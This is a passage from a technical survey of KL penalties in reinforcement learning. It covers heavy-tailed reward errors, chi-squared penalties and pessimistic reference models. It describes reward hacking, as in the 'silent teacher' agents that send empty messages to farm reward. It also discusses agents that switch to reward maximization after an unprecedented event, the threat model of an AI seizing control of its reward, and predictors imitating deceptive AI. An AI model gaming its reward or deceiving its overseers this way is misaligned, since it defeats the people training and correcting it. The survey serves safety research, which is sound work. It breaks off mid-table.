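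Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give a counterexample in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Utility has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a utility between −1 and 1 receive an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs are scored exactly. An output has about one chance in 800 of being in this mediocre range and scoring above 6 because of its error, but only one in a billion of having a utility above 6. Selecting for high scores therefore selects mediocre outputs. The paper gives the limit of average utility as 0, but it should be 1, because outputs with a utility near 1 need a smaller error to pass a high threshold. With either limit, stricter selection eventually stops improving average utility.

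*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) shows that the strong form can occur even with light tails once the error may depend on the goal. In one of the paper's examples, a lighter tail makes the goal collapse sooner. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence may explain why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though they also consider it possible that the OpenAI reward models in that study had heavy-tailed errors.

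### What measurements of reward models show

Measuring the error directly requires knowing the true utility, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward instead. The reward is the sum of the utility and the error, so a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error. Otherwise, heavy tails in the utility and the error would have to cancel. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B.

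The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Because random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a reference model, the researchers also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens. Starling's scores on these were approximately normal.

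Samples of this size contain little information about outputs rarer than one in ten thousand, and the outputs that mattered in the Pareto example occurred at most once in a billion. The researchers therefore also searched for extreme scores with an adversarial method that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the reward. The best text it found had a score of 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, and a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this text 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. Best-of-n sampling with about 1.7 million samples would produce the same divergence. (The paper prints the −0.33 average without its minus sign, but only a negative value gives the stated gain.)

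Because the text was improbable and its score unremarkable, the KL penalty for producing it would outweigh the extra reward with β above about 0.002. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger search might still find something worse.

Starling dates from 2023, and newer reward models have since been tested. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, gave to attempts at competition mathematics problems. The overall distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but the top 20 percent of scores closely followed the tail of a normal distribution in all the examples shown. This too is evidence about fairly common outputs and doesn't show whether the far tail is heavy.

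*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but with most of the reward models, the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance. Most of the highest-scoring answers can then be incorrect, even if all the score distributions have light tails.

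Suppose half of all answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. Correct and incorrect answers are then equally common among scores above 2, but incorrect ones are almost 200 times as common among scores above 5. This resembles the counterexample of Kwa and colleagues, in which the size of the error depended on the quality of the output. In the experiments, best-of-n sampling with imperfect reward models often improved slowly, levelled off or got worse as n grew, although the chance that the samples included a correct answer rose quickly.

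For typical reward models, dependence between error and quality therefore looks like a more immediate problem than heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to matter more when the reward comes from real-world outcomes, such as an agent's trading profit. The tests on reward models do not cover such rewards.

### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that a policy with a high reward and a tiny divergence exists, but not that training will reach it. Kwa and colleagues note that weakening the penalty may more plausibly increase both the reward and the divergence, and true utility may then rise as well.

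They consider a cap on divergence more dangerous. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. In this example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, errors have the Pareto tail, and the cap is 10 nats. If the policy already uses 9 nats to improve quality, using the tenth the same way adds 0.23 to the reward. Using it to favor outputs with errors above a million would add about 40,000. Maximizing the proxy reward under the cap therefore shifts all 10 nats from quality to exploitation.

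The forum post originally said that observers might find it impossible to distinguish a policy that had learned to use extreme outputs from the reference policy. A reader objected that a policy can learn to use such outputs only if some of them appear during training, where developers could see them. Even if the outputs were too rare to find by reading samples, the reader argued, rewards large enough to change the policy would stand out as outliers. One of the researchers accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

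The Pareto example supports the reader's point. Ziegler and colleagues' runs used two million episodes. That many samples from the reference would contain about two outputs with rewards above 100 and have a 0.2 percent chance of containing one above 1,000. The policies with the smallest divergences rely on the rarest outputs, so they are the hardest to learn. But training samples from the current policy, which changes with each update. If outputs with moderately large errors resemble those with extreme ones, each update makes outputs with still larger errors easier to find.

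Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO in a test designed to make a reward error easy to exploit. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted β to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" unusually often. Later it consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. The policy could discover the error easily because each additional "the" raised the reward. The experiment shows that PPO with an adaptive penalty can exploit a heavy-tailed error when one exists, but the researchers caution that the outcome depends on training settings.

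The researcher who conceded the point about outliers still worried about future training methods. A system might become so effective at pursuing reward that it produced its first extreme output in deployment, or it might learn from simulated situations that people cannot inspect. He did not claim that the field was moving in this direction.

### Bounding the reward

A limit on the reward of each output removes the problem in its pure form. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality gives

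gain ≤ R · √(KL/2)

so a policy with almost no divergence can gain almost nothing. Clipping would have prevented the runaway reward in the experiment with "the". Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, and a program that only marks answers right or wrong gives a bounded reward from the start.

A limit on the reward has to apply to each output, not just to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider maximizing a bounded function of the average reward minus the KL divergence from the reference model. A policy can bring that function close to its upper bound with a few outputs that have extremely high reward, while adding almost no divergence. It can then improve the objective only by reducing the divergence, so every nearly optimal policy has about the same utility as the reference model.

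Clipping the reward protects against absurdly high scores for bad outputs, but it also hides how bad the worst outcomes are, which creates errors when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Consider a trade that earns 1 unit 99 times out of 100 and loses 1,000 units the other time. It loses about 9 units on average, but if rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, its average reward is 0.98. An agent trained on the clipped reward would make this trade at every opportunity. Kwa and colleagues cite trading as a task where a bounded reward removes the incentive to consider very large gains and losses.

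Even where a bounded reward is appropriate, it doesn't help if the reward model gives its highest score to the wrong output.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another remedy is to penalize the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(y)/ρ(y) over the policy's outputs, minus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

gain ≤ √( χ² · variance of the reward under the reference )

In the Pareto example the variance is 0.75, so a gain of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The policies from Kwa and colleagues' construction have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 when the threshold is 1,000 and about 100 million when it is a million. As the threshold rises, their KL divergence falls but their chi-squared divergence grows.

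This protection requires a finite variance. If the tail falls only as x^−1.5, the average is finite but the variance is not. The same construction with c = 10 and a threshold of 10 billion then raises the average reward by 30 at a chi-squared divergence of 0.001. A fixed cap on every output's probability ratio, as in a quantilizer, still limits the gain, because the cap requires only a finite average to work.

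Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee for chi-squared penalties on states and actions, but it also assumes finite variances because it measures gains in standard deviations. Their theorem suggests a coefficient of σ · √(1 − r²) on the square root of the divergence, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with true utility under the reference policy. The coefficient rises as the correlation weakens, from 0.6σ at r = 0.8 to 0.87σ at r = 0.5. In their experiments, chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients than KL penalties.

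Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, applied the idea to learning from a fixed set of human comparisons. Their argument rests on how a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference's outputs to the policy's. If its root-mean-square error in comparing two outputs is ε when both come from the reference, then its average error in comparing one of the policy's outputs with one of the reference's is at most

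ε · √(1 + χ²)

At a chi-squared divergence of 3, the error can at most double. The KL divergence cannot take the place of χ² in this bound.

The χPO method changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities with the ratio plus its logarithm. The target becomes the best policy under both a KL penalty and a chi-squared penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.05, this policy can make an output at most about 18 times as likely as it was under the reference. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is 485 million times.

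One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows what this achieves with a bounded reward. The reference gives a dependable answer with a utility of 0.5 half the time, a worthless one 49.9 percent of the time, and each of two rare answers 0.05 percent of the time. The learner knows that one rare answer has a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0, but not which is which. With 1,000 comparisons of the reference's outputs, there is a 14 percent chance that neither rare answer appears, in which case the learner has to guess. With β at 0.05, the ideal policies would have the following average utilities.

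| Policy | Wrong guess | Right guess |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The KL-penalized policy acts on the guess, choosing its preferred rare answer 96 percent of the time. Under the combined penalty, that answer's probability rises only to 0.5 percent, and the policy nearly always gives the dependable one, avoiding the loss from a wrong guess but also missing the gain from a right one. Much of this difference comes from the choice of β, since raising it to 0.15 would bring the KL penalty alone to 0.47 with a wrong guess. But even with the best β for each method, Huang and colleagues find that as the data grow, DPO's shortfall relative to always giving the dependable answer shrinks far more slowly than χPO's.

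They also compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's summaries beat a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
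| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, with β at 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that its performance suffers less from long training and a badly chosen β. For the same β, it also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence, so the table does not show which method would do better at equal divergence. Huang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

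With enough comparisons, χPO provably does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the reference covers well. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a different method, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proves one for a method that also combines the two penalties. The number of comparisons χPO needs grows with the chi-squared divergence between the policy to be matched and the reference, so its guarantee is weak for valuable outputs that the reference almost never produces.

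Huang and colleagues also assume in their proof that true rewards are bounded and that human choices follow the standard model that DPO uses. They prove that no method can offer the same guarantee from a fixed set of comparisons if preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

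## What if the reference model only predicts trusted behaviour?

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to the reference model, but developers trust the reference only because it learned to predict people. If the reference gives noticeable probability to things people would never do, the policy can learn to do them while staying close to the reference.

### What prediction training leaves uncorrected

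Pretraining minimizes the forward KL divergence, which averages over what people write. A model therefore does badly if it gives a low probability to something people often write, but loses very little by giving some probability to things they never write. *Interactions with other approaches*, a post by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues on fine-tuning predictive models, points out that pretrained models say many things no human would as a result.

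The divergence that matters for safety is in the other direction, from the policy to the people. Recordings of people aren't enough to compute it, because it depends on how likely people would have been to do each thing the policy does. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) describes the same obstacle for agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations, which can be used to estimate the divergence from the expert to the agent but not from the agent to the expert.

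Even if trusted people and the policy are both close to the reference, they can be far from each other, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, that inequality guarantees that two towns within 10 kilometres of a third are within 20 kilometres of each other. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell show how this fails for KL divergence with a simple example in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*. Suppose trusted people never press a certain button, while the reference and the trained policy both press it 0.5 percent of the time. The divergence from the people to the reference is 0.005 nats and the divergence from the policy to the reference is zero, but the divergence from the policy to the people is infinite.

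The problem remains if people press the button very rarely instead of never, though the divergence is then finite. Suppose they press it once in a trillion opportunities and the reference presses it once in a thousand. The forward divergence is then about 0.001 nats per opportunity, so correcting the error would barely reduce the training loss. A policy that always presses the button diverges from people's behaviour by 27.6 nats per opportunity, but from the reference by only 6.9.

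### A one-time price for a new goal

The paper's main theorem is about Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that treats every computer program that makes predictions as a hypothesis. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Bayes' rule adjusts the weights as data arrive. Nobody could run it exactly, but Solomonoff induction is a standard model of careful and open-minded reasoning.

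In the theorem, trusted people act for a while and the predictor learns from them. A reinforcement learning agent then takes over, with the predictor as its reference. An event is any condition on the history so far, such as that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. The theorem applies the first time an event happens. Its proof has the following steps.

1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions, and add an instruction: once the event has happened, predict the actions of a policy that nearly maximizes reward.
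2. The addition makes the program longer by Δ bits. These have to describe the event, the reward, a search for good actions and a number that determines when the search stops. The altered program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
3. Until the event happens, the original and the altered program make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
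4. Every program has an altered version of this kind. When the event happens, the altered programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of all the weight. The predictor therefore gives any series of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it.

A policy that starts to maximize reward after the event therefore diverges from the predictor by at most Δ · ln 2 nats, however long it continues. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which makes its bound about twice as large as the proof requires.) The bound doesn't depend on the people's real habits. Even if they would never maximize reward this way, their past behaviour can't establish what they would do after something unprecedented, so an open-minded predictor has to allow for many possibilities.

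The policy can also wait for a suitable event before it switches behaviour. Until then it can imitate the reference exactly, which adds no divergence, so it can use its whole KL budget on the switch.

More training data makes the predictor more accurate, but it affects the bound only by using up simple events, which leaves more complicated ones for the agent to wait for. Simple new events don't run out quickly. For example, reaching step 10^100 for the first time is as unprecedented as reaching step 10^6, and it takes hardly any longer to describe. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It compares this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

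The theorem gives no value for Δ. The paper describes the fixed part, the code for the search and for Bayes' rule, as small, but what counts as small in this theory could still be large compared with the budgets that developers use. If the whole addition took 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of code, the switch would require up to 693 nats. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy could still switch in about 1.5 percent of episodes. An agent with a fixed allowance of 0.01 nats per token would accumulate 693 nats after about 69,000 tokens, so the result is most worrying for agents that run for a long time.

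It also shows only that a policy with near-maximal reward lies close to the predictor. Whether such a policy is dangerous depends on an assumption the paper takes from earlier work, that a capable agent can permanently get near-maximal reward only by seizing control of how people reward it.

Replacing KL with total variation distance, another common measure, makes the problem worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. The paper proves that under a cap on this distance, the best policy raises an action's probability only if the action is optimal for reward, even if the reference perfectly copies the trusted people and they would never take that action. KL at least keeps an action's probability at zero if the reference gives it zero, so the paper attributes the problem to the reference.

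Neural networks may not resemble Solomonoff induction closely. The paper cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. But *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that networks fitted to demonstrations in simulated robot tasks can become overconfident in situations far from the data, where a Bayesian predictor would be uncertain. The KL penalty then steered the trained policy towards poor actions. A real reference model's probabilities may therefore be unreliable in unfamiliar situations in a different way, by ruling out some new behaviours for no good reason.

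### The silent teacher

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* tested whether anything similar happens with a real language model by training an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The pretrained version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's replies and also served as the teacher's reference model. After each reply, a small classifier scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

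The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was strong enough to stop the agent from learning at all. They built a KL limit into the policy instead. The agent's network adjusted Mixtral's next-token probabilities and chose how much of the remaining KL budget to use on each token. Training lasted 6 million steps, and the budget rose gradually to its final value over the first half. Three agents had a final budget of 20 nats per episode and four had 10 nats, though the researchers discarded one of those four because it had learned to get much less reward than the others.

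The teachers learned to send empty messages. These tend to get empty replies from the student, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5 each. Rewards add up over the episode, so many empty exchanges can earn more than a few proper ones. If an empty exchange takes 10 tokens and a proper one takes 50, then 200 tokens have room for twenty empty exchanges, worth 10 points, or four proper ones, worth at most 4. Limiting each score didn't prevent this, because the agent could increase the number of scores.

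Most of the divergence came in the first few messages. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so the teacher could stay silent with almost no further divergence. The agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which added divergence only once and left room for more replies. The agents with 10 nats didn't have enough for this switch and didn't always get empty replies, but they still used nearly all their budget to move the conversation towards silence.

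The researchers retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens, twice the original length, to test whether the teacher would behave more normally. The total budget stayed the same, which halved the average divergence per token. With 10 nats, empty messages made up about the same share of the teacher's turns as before, and with 20 nats they made up a larger share.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The margins of error were between 2 and 5 percentage points.

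| Comparison | Teacher judged better | Teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Reference against 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

A policy can make a behaviour certain while staying within 10 nats of the reference model only if the reference produces that behaviour at least once in 22,000 times. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agents had probably moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is a guess, since nobody measured how often real teachers fall silent. Mixtral's training text may also include blank templates and damaged transcripts, in which one empty message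 tends to follow another. In that case Mixtral was predicting its data correctly, and the problem was that the data included more than the behaviour of good teachers.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment leaves one premise of the theory untested. The theorem relies on reward-maximizing behaviour being simple to describe, since "maximize the reward" is a short instruction. Silence, however, would be just as simple if it earned no reward. They also say that current models and training methods are too weak to show the failure in the form the theorem predicts. The experiment does support the narrower claim that reinforcement learning can reinforce a simple behaviour that the reference model rarely shows and make it permanent, with only a small initial KL penalty.

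### A pessimistic reference

The paper proposes using a reference model that underestimates the probabilities of actions. The idea comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that acts alone only when it is sure the person it imitates might act the same way. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of all its hypotheses. The pessimistic imitator instead ranks its hypotheses from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person for help.

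Suppose two hypotheses are left. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator chooses A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.3, and asks for help the remaining 30 percent of the time.

If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses the imitator keeps, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give it. A policy then diverges from this reference at least as much as it diverges from the person, so a 10-nat budget measured against the reference keeps the policy within 10 nats of the person. The altered programs in the theorem no longer help the agent, because adding a hypothesis can only lower the minimum. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true description is at most α/w, where w is that description's starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, that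 chance is at most 1 percent.

The slogan in the paper's title then changes from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The guarantee still lets the policy diverge from the reference model by up to 10 nats.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. An employee chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three clients, such as whether it has a Michelin star, and clients leave if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about how the employee decides. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, each with about 12,000 client requests, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

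They also proved that requests for help become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. The proven limit on that sum is very loose, about 10^50 if all the hypotheses in the travel example start with equal weight, so the evidence that requests stay manageable comes from the simulation. A further theorem shows that anything sufficiently unlikely when the person acts remains unlikely when the imitator acts, but this guarantee improves only with a power of the logarithm of how rare the event is.

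Nobody can yet build such a reference for a language model. The exact method has to weigh a vast number of hypotheses, whereas ordinary training produces a single network. The method also assumes that one hypothesis describes the person exactly, which no model of a real person does. Developers have to set α without knowing that hypothesis's starting weight. If the hypotheses disagree too much, the reference may give every action a probability near zero, so the agent must be free to refuse to act, and someone must be available to help it.

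An obvious approximation is to train several networks and use their lowest prediction. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* doesn't endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the important hypotheses. In the tests with simulated robots, combining several networks did not fully prevent overconfidence away from the data.

### Methods that need less

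Other work keeps part of the idea without requiring the agent to weigh every hypothesis. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that asks a mentor what to do whenever its situation is too unlike those it has seen. They prove that its average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests become rarer, even if some mistakes are permanent. The agent needs a measure of distance between situations, and nearby situations must call for similar actions. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of values needed to describe a situation grows. With ten values, the bound on the total shortfall from the mentor's reward after T steps grows as T^(21/22), almost in proportion to T. A language model's internal description of a text uses thousands of values.

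Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer an algorithm that developers can run on existing language models. It picks one of k models at random, draws a candidate output from it, and computes each model's probability of producing that output. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it gives no answer. With two models and s set to 1, a text that one model produces once in 100 times and the other once in 100,000 would, if drawn, have a 0.2 percent chance of being accepted. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are or define "unsafe".

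The method works well against a flaw hidden in one model, such as code its developer planted. It offers less protection against errors that come from prediction training, because models trained on similar text may all give too much probability to the same simple behaviours. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless models may agree on so little that the algorithm rarely answers, and that their guarantee doesn't cover harms that build up over several interactions.

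Developers could instead make the reward model pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overrating outputs, then trains a policy against it. A KL penalty greatly improved the policy's performance under the original reward model, but under the pessimistic one the policy did better without the penalty and ended up far from the reference model. If this holds more widely, the quality of the reference model matters less, but success then depends entirely on how well the reward model scores unfamiliar outputs.

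A reader of the paper on the forum LessWrong compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which are pictures changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Some defences against these examine the picture at several scales, so the reader suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens. By the data processing inequality, a penalty on summaries cannot exceed the penalty on the full text if both use the same reference. But summaries fall into few enough kinds to count in records of real conversations, an advantage the reader didn't mention. Someone could count how often real teachers stay silent throughout a conversation and compare that directly with how often the policy does.

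### Is human text a safe thing to predict?

Even a perfect predictor might be a poor reference, because a pretrained model predicts everything in its training text, not only the behaviour of people developers trust. The text includes lies, fraud and manipulation, and a growing amount of it comes from other AI systems. A policy can adopt any of this with only a small KL penalty if the reference already gives it substantial probability.

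*Conditioning Predictive Models* explains that to predict text well, a model has to infer who or what produced it. The paper gives the example of a report that Evan Hubinger, one of its authors, has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he has gone home to his family, while one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. Similarly, a model asked for research better than anyone has published might infer that an AI wrote the research, and then predict what such an AI would write. If that AI would deceive its readers, an accurate prediction will be deceptive too. The paper argues that a system imitating a malign superintelligence deserves no more trust than a person doing the same.

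Training with a KL penalty doesn't determine which author the model predicts. On the Bayesian reading, the reward is evidence about the text. But as Hubinger and colleagues note, a reward for helpfulness is consistent with text from a helpful AI, an AI that pretends to be helpful, and several other sources. Suppose one in a thousand helpful-looking replies under the reference model comes from imitating an AI that pretends. If sincere and pretended replies get the same reward, the optimal policy keeps that proportion for any β. If the pretended replies score one point higher and β is 0.1, they make up about 96 percent of helpful-looking replies.

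Hubinger and colleagues' main answer is to condition the model on human authors, through prompts or training that make an AI author unlikely. They consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models. However, developers can condition only on things that appear in the data. A web address or a date is good evidence of who wrote a page, but someone may have faked or mislabelled it. Developers also usually train chat assistants to act as AIs, which Hubinger and colleagues advise against because the model may then predict what AIs do.

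One reply is that developers rarely need to use the raw pretrained model as the reference. They can filter its training text, or fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. Hubinger and colleagues think that fine-tuning on chosen text is mostly safe, since it resembles further pretraining and gives the model much more evidence about the intended author than a prompt can. They are more worried about fine-tuning on a model's own outputs, which makes the model more likely to predict AI-written text. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the trained policy carries a similar risk.

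Human feedback may also correct some of what pretraining doesn't. If approval reflects how likely a person would be to say something, training on approval penalizes outputs that no person would say. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety in models trained this way might be desirable for safety. A reference model already trained this way should therefore be better than a raw predictor, at least on the kinds of output that people have judged.

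Filtering and tuning only slowly increase the divergence that bad behaviour requires, though. Reducing the share of deceptive outputs from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand raises the divergence needed to make deception certain from 4.6 to 9.2 nats, and every further tenfold reduction adds only 2.3 nats. Fine-tuning also minimizes a forward divergence and can only use examples of situations that have already occurred. The altered programs in the theorem fit those examples as well as the originals do, so even after an ideal Bayesian predictor is tuned, a policy can still switch behaviour with little divergence following an unprecedented event.

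A more radical response is to stop using the predictor as a model to imitate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, again including Michael Cohen, propose this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They worry that a model trained to imitate human text also learns to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. They would first convert most of the training text into records of who said what. If a character in a novel says that nobody will ever switch him off, the data would record that the character said so. The predictor would then estimate whether statements about the world are true, and training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. A separate program could use the predictor to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high.

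Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about training, this process is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that nothing in training encourages. The proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They specify what the text conversion must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. If developers trained a policy to pass the predictor's checks, the predictor's harm estimates would become another proxy reward, and the policy could learn to exploit their errors.

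## Can a model stay close to human behaviour and still exceed it?

Even if the reference model copied trusted people perfectly, a tight KL budget would keep the policy from taking the best action in situations where people almost never take it. A budget loose enough to allow that action also allows equally rare harmful ones, because the penalty depends only on how probable an action is under the reference. Developers then have to rely on the reward to distinguish the best action from the harmful ones, even though they added the penalty because the reward may be wrong.

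### Move 37

The best-known example of a rare and excellent action comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a history of the project, says the program's 37th move in the second game helped win that game and overturned centuries of traditional wisdom. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, says in an online exhibit by the Barbican Centre that no experienced human would have played it. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a player would choose it.

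Playing such a move with certainty takes 9.2 nats, which fits within a budget of 10 nats per game. With a budget of 1 nat, a policy could play it in at most 16 percent of games. Playing 100 moves this unusual in one game would take 921 nats. Even moves that people choose one time in 20 take 3 nats each, so a 10-nat budget allows only three of them. Whether a policy can play superhuman Go within a budget therefore depends mostly on how often it has to depart from human play.

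Playing an equally rare blunder as often as move 37 requires the same divergence from the pretrained model. Suppose the reward is the chance of winning, which is 50 percent with the usual move and 60 percent with move 37. With β at 0.05, the best policy plays move 37 about once in 1,350 games, but with β at 0.01, it plays it 69 percent of the time. If the program wrongly gave an equally rare blunder the same 10-point advantage, it would play the blunder just as often.

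A move's rarity is also weak evidence that human players couldn't find it. Lee Sedol won the fourth game helped by his move 78, and Google DeepMind puts the chance of that move at one in 10,000, the same as for move 37. A budget tight enough to exclude move 37 would therefore have excluded Lee's move too.

### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict experts' moves, and the program used it to focus its search on likely moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After 36 hours of training, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0.

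Better network design explains part of that score. Two changes to the network each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer test of human data. Master used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but also drew on human games and hand-designed features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so human data had not held it to human level. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11.

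Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences from human play and later preferred previously unknown variations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the approach to those two games.

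These programs did not need a human reference because the rules of the game determine who wins. A policy that maximizes wins does what its designers want, and a bad move can at worst lose the game. The case for a KL penalty is much stronger when the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want and a bad action has consequences outside the game.

### Search with a human reference

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for a method between imitation and self-play. Imitation alone tends to produce players weaker than the people they copy. For example, each of the Maia chess programs learned from about 10 million online games between players of similar rating. The strongest copies players rated 1900 to 1999 but is hundreds of points weaker than they are, except in very fast games, where people have little time to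 plan.

The researchers added planning through Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores possible continuations of the game. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · ρ · √N / (n + 1)

Here Q is the move's estimated value, ρ is its probability under the imitation model, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. A move that people rarely play gets few tries unless its estimated value is very high. The result approximately maximizes value minus a KL penalty, which is stronger when c is larger. The penalty uses forward KL, but the researchers did not find its exact form critical.

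The table shows how often, in percent, the program's first choice was the move a person had played. The margin of error is about 0.1.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
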